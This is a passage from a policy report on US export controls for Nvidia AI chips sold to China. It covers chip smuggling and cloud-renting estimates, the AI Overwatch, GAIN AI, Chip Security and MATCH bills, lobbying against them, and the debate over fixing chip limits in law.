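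Such a check works only if the chip runs the software and its replies are hard to fake. A smuggler could leave off the optional software that Nvidia favoured in 2025. Even then, a large group of chips that never reported after delivery would give inspectors a reason to visit. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory, but these checks could not detect unauthorised renting, because a rented chip in Malaysia would correctly report its location.

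### Leakage as an argument for and against sales

Supporters of sales argue that China gets American chips anyway, so blocking sales mostly costs American companies revenue. Opponents reply that leaks are a reason to improve enforcement, and that smuggled chips are fewer and more expensive than legal ones would be.

The smuggling estimates support the opponents of legal sales. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, while Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s late that year, when they expected to buy them legally. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys fewer of them.

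The H20 ban allows a more direct comparison between smuggled chips and lost sales. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. At $12,000 per chip, the $10.5 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia lost or expected to lose amounts to about 875,000 chips, or 131,000 H100-equivalents. The reported smuggling could therefore have replaced about a third of the lost training power, but only about 4% of the lost memory bandwidth. Actual smuggling was probably higher, though some of it would have happened without the ban.

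Supporters of sales are right that bans encourage smuggling. Epoch AI thinks the H20 ban increased it, and that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban. Licensed H200s could also reduce that demand, but only in part of the market, because Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Legal sales are easier to monitor than smuggling, but mainly at the time of sale. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires exporters to list remote users, while smugglers report nothing. Once the chips are in China, however, BIS can verify little of what exporters report. It could more easily supervise chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, because those chips stay in countries where American officials may be able to inspect them, and the owner can cut off a customer.

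An Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Fudzilla (2025) defended foreign cloud services that run on American hardware as good for national security. Renting keeps Chinese developers using CUDA without giving them the chips. But it also gave them access to Blackwells and, unlike the H200 licences, set no limit on how many they could use.

The opponents' answer about smuggling does not apply to renting. ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents is more than the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought the January rule would allow China to buy. Better enforcement could not have stopped China's access to this computing power, because most of that access was legal.

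Enforcement could do more about smuggling, since so much of the alleged volume involves two companies. But investigators often discover a scheme only after the chips have arrived, and Congress approved only about $10 million to enforce the end-use restrictions, which is 0.4% of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion.

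## Congress's attempts to limit the president's discretion

Congress approved the $10 million for enforcement, but it did not vote on any of the decisions BIS had to enforce. The Trump administration banned, permitted and put a charge on sales of Nvidia's chips between April 2025 and January 2026 using only notices to the company, a promise of licences, a presidential proclamation and a BIS rule.

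The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) explains that Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch, passing four main export-control statutes since 1949. The latest, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sets goals and procedures for BIS but no performance level above which BIS must refuse a chip. One of its few firm limits is a ban on licence fees. The act also exempts BIS's decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge agencies in court. A president can therefore change policy on a chip simply by changing his instructions to BIS.

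### American buyers first: the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025, championed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. It would not have limited how powerful an exported chip could be, so Nvidia could still have sold H200s to China if BIS licensed the sale and American buyers had been offered the chips first.

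The Senate included the act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Senate, House Start Crafting Conference 2026 NDAA* reports that senators approved the bill by 77 to 20 on 9 October 2025. The vote was on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of support for the chip provision.

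Negotiators reconciling the House and Senate versions then dropped the GAIN AI Act after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. According to Faisal, Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The January 2026 rule revived the idea in a weaker form by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

### The AI Overwatch Act

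Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), treated all advanced chips alike. BIS would have had to notify Congress 30 days before licensing one for China, and Congress could have blocked the licence by joint resolution. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), these rules would have applied to any chip at least as capable as the H20.

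On 21 January 2026 Mast's committee approved a stricter version by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) described the main change as a two-year ban on Blackwell sales. According to Roll Call (2026), Mast said the new text drew partly on technical assistance from the administration. The committee did not vote on a rival bill by Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, that would also have banned the H200.

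The most detailed later version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered to the House defence bill in June. It would require BIS to refuse all licences for China for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the threshold BIS set in January, and for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed the much lower 2023 limits. BIS could still license other advanced chips after notifying Congress.

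Applied to the chips in this debate, the June text gives these results:

| Chip | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 30-day notice | Memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes a second |
| H100 and H200 | 30-day notice | TPP of 15,800, and on sale before 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 30-day notice if its TPP is below 21,000 | Estimates run from 20,800 to 21,000 |
| B300 | Refusal | TPP far above 21,000 |
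| B30A | Refusal | TPP above 21,000 by IFP's estimate, and new to the market |
| A new chip with the H20's specifications | 30-day notice | Processing speed below the limits for new chips |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Outside the bill | Designed for workstations |

This clause on new chips counts processing speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could launch another chip like the H20 in 2027 and still apply for licences. Khawam's claim that chipmakers could not design future products around the January version, which already had the clause, is therefore not quite right. The bill also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, however the buyer uses them, so Chinese companies could keep ordering the RTX Pro 5500 for inference, subject to the existing BIS limits.

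The H200 would remain legal to sell, but BIS would have to give Congress assurances that now come mostly from the exporter. It would have to certify that the government had no information that the buyer supported the Chinese military, which would be difficult for sales to Tencent because of its Defense Department listing. BIS would also have to certify that the sale did not harm the American advantage in installed computing power, and any sale would reduce that advantage slightly. Based on the earlier estimates of 16 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.8 million in China, selling 89,000 H200s would lower the ratio from 8.9 to 8.5. Officials could refuse every sale on this ground or decide that the change was too small to matter.

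Congress would find it hard to use its power to block a licence. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Congress would have to finish within 30 days, and the president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to sign. To leave time for an override, both chambers would have to pass the resolution in less than three weeks.

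The procedure comes from the law on arms sales. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, none of which has stopped a sale. Mast's original bill would have given chip resolutions priority for a vote, but his June text omits those procedures. Senators Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with four other senators. It requires the 30-day wait but does not mention a resolution.

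The notice would still have some effect, because members of Congress would learn who was buying the chips and how many before a sale, and they could publicly embarrass the administration or hold up its other business. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, also values the certification about supply because it should keep American companies from waiting behind Chinese ones for chips.

The June text would cancel all existing licences for China and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. These measures could have a larger immediate effect on the H200 than the 30-day review. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could end the freeze quickly or let it continue indefinitely. The department would have to determine in the strategy whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if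 it could get American chips, which is one of the main disagreements between supporters and opponents of the sales.

The bill follows the lock-in argument for other countries. Approved American cloud companies could send chips to most of the world without a licence, as long as they kept control of the chips and kept most of their own computing power in the United States.

### Location checks and chipmaking equipment

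Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the defence bill in another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting whether an exported AI chip had been diverted, such as a location check or regular audits of the data centre. The act would not ban any chip, and the department could not use it to require a remote kill switch or new hardware. The department could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

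The limit on kill switches partly addresses the suspicion that China's internet regulator raised about the H20 in 2025. It may not satisfy Beijing, because an American company or official could still learn where a chip was.

Nvidia has already gone part of the way towards what the bill would require. At the end of November 2026, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. In 2025, Nvidia had argued that such software should be optional.

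The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips and would leave sales of the H200 and Blackwell unchanged. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives its full name as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. The act would restrict sales to China by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to match American controls. Both governments have often been slow to copy American rules, so much of the act's effect depends on how Washington responds if either misses the deadline.

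An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for American permission. These machines need regular repairs and parts, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Of the three bills, the MATCH Act will probably most affect whether denying China advanced chips works over the long term, because withholding Nvidia's chips achieves less if Huawei can make enough of its own.

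| Bill | H200 sales to China | Blackwell sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Allowed with a licence, after American buyers | Allowed with a licence, after American buyers |
| AI Overwatch Act | Allowed with a licence, after notice to Congress | Barred for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | No new limit | No new limit |
| MATCH Act | No new limit | No new limit |

### Lobbying, Huang's resignation and the December agreement

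A former congressional staff member told Reuters that Nvidia was the biggest opponent of the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that the bills could weaken American competitiveness and complicate export policy. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly agreed with a post that called the AI Overwatch Act an attack on presidential authority.

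Days before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar criticisms of the bill, some with the same typing error. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not establish who, if anyone, had paid for the posts. Mast blamed Nvidia, but there is no public proof that it was involved.

The bills advanced slowly until the autumn. In July lawmakers moved to add all three to the Senate's defence bill, and the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October only a committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

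In November Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. Beijing denied the allegation. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected a licence or a shipment, but it made Nvidia's close ties to the White House harder to defend. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

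Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that Trump had vouched for him and that members of both parties responded by calling for tighter limits. Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and he testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would require Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. Banks asked why Huang now said he supported a bill that Nvidia had spent millions to defeat. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

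Shortly before the hearing, Scott agreed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, and his was the last approval needed. The agreed version of the AI Overwatch Act would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which BIS had limited by rule two weeks earlier.

On 4 December Faisal reported that leaders expected to release the combined defence bill within days, so neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Negotiators had removed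 the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier, but this time the committee chairmen supported the chip provisions and Nvidia was politically weaker.

The 18-month bar on Blackwell sales is the most important detail to check when the text appears. The June version has no expiry date, but it stops BIS from changing the bill's limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department submits its strategy, which may be what Axios meant by a two-year ban. If the 18 months are a shorter form of the same provision, BIS could loosen the limits once they ended, but Blackwell sales would not become legal automatically. Counted from the end of 2026, the period would end in mid-2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends.

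### Whether to fix limits in law

A law barring the sale of weakened Blackwell chips to China would make the American position more predictable. In October 2025 the main obstacle to such a sale was opposition from Trump's advisers, and different advisers might have decided otherwise. Under the law, Nvidia would know not to design such a chip for China, and Beijing would know that it could not obtain one by withholding magnets.

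The bills would do much less for a company that wants to keep selling a permitted chip, because they limit what the president may allow but not what he may ban. BIS could still stop H200 sales overnight with a notice like the one that cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in 2025. None of the published AI Overwatch texts mentions the 25% tariff, so the president could continue to charge for H200 sales.

Opponents of fixed limits argue that a president needs to be able to offer chips in negotiations, as in the 2025 magnet talks. The AI Overwatch Act would still let American negotiators offer H200s after notifying Congress, but not Blackwells. Being unable to offer Blackwells could hurt the United States in a severe shortage, but it could also help the negotiators, because Beijing would have less reason to demand a concession the president has no power to make.

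Technical limits in a law may also become outdated before Congress revises them. BIS replaced its 2022 chip limits after a year because Nvidia had designed chips to get around them. By contrast, Congress tightened controls on commercial satellites in a 1998 defence bill and did not restore the president's power to relax them until 2013. A similar delay could matter for chips because Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 970, with a TPP of about 32,000, in late 2028. The United States might then be refusing to sell chips weaker than those Chinese companies could buy at home, although Huawei might still be unable to make enough of its own.

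The June text partly addresses this problem. After the two years, BIS could change the limits if it consulted Congress, a majority of the departments that review licences agreed, and the change did not harm national security. BIS could tighten controls sooner under its existing powers, so the waiting period mainly prevents it from allowing more sales.

Khawam proposes having Congress review Blackwell sales too, without banning them outright. The model is again arms sales, which Congress influences mostly through private consultation before the formal notice. The State Department shows committees a planned sale weeks in advance and usually waits if a senior member objects, which lets the president drop the sale quietly. But this depends on the administration's cooperation. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored such an objection and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel.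 An administration that wanted to sell chips could do the same, and Congress would again need a veto-proof majority to stop the sale.
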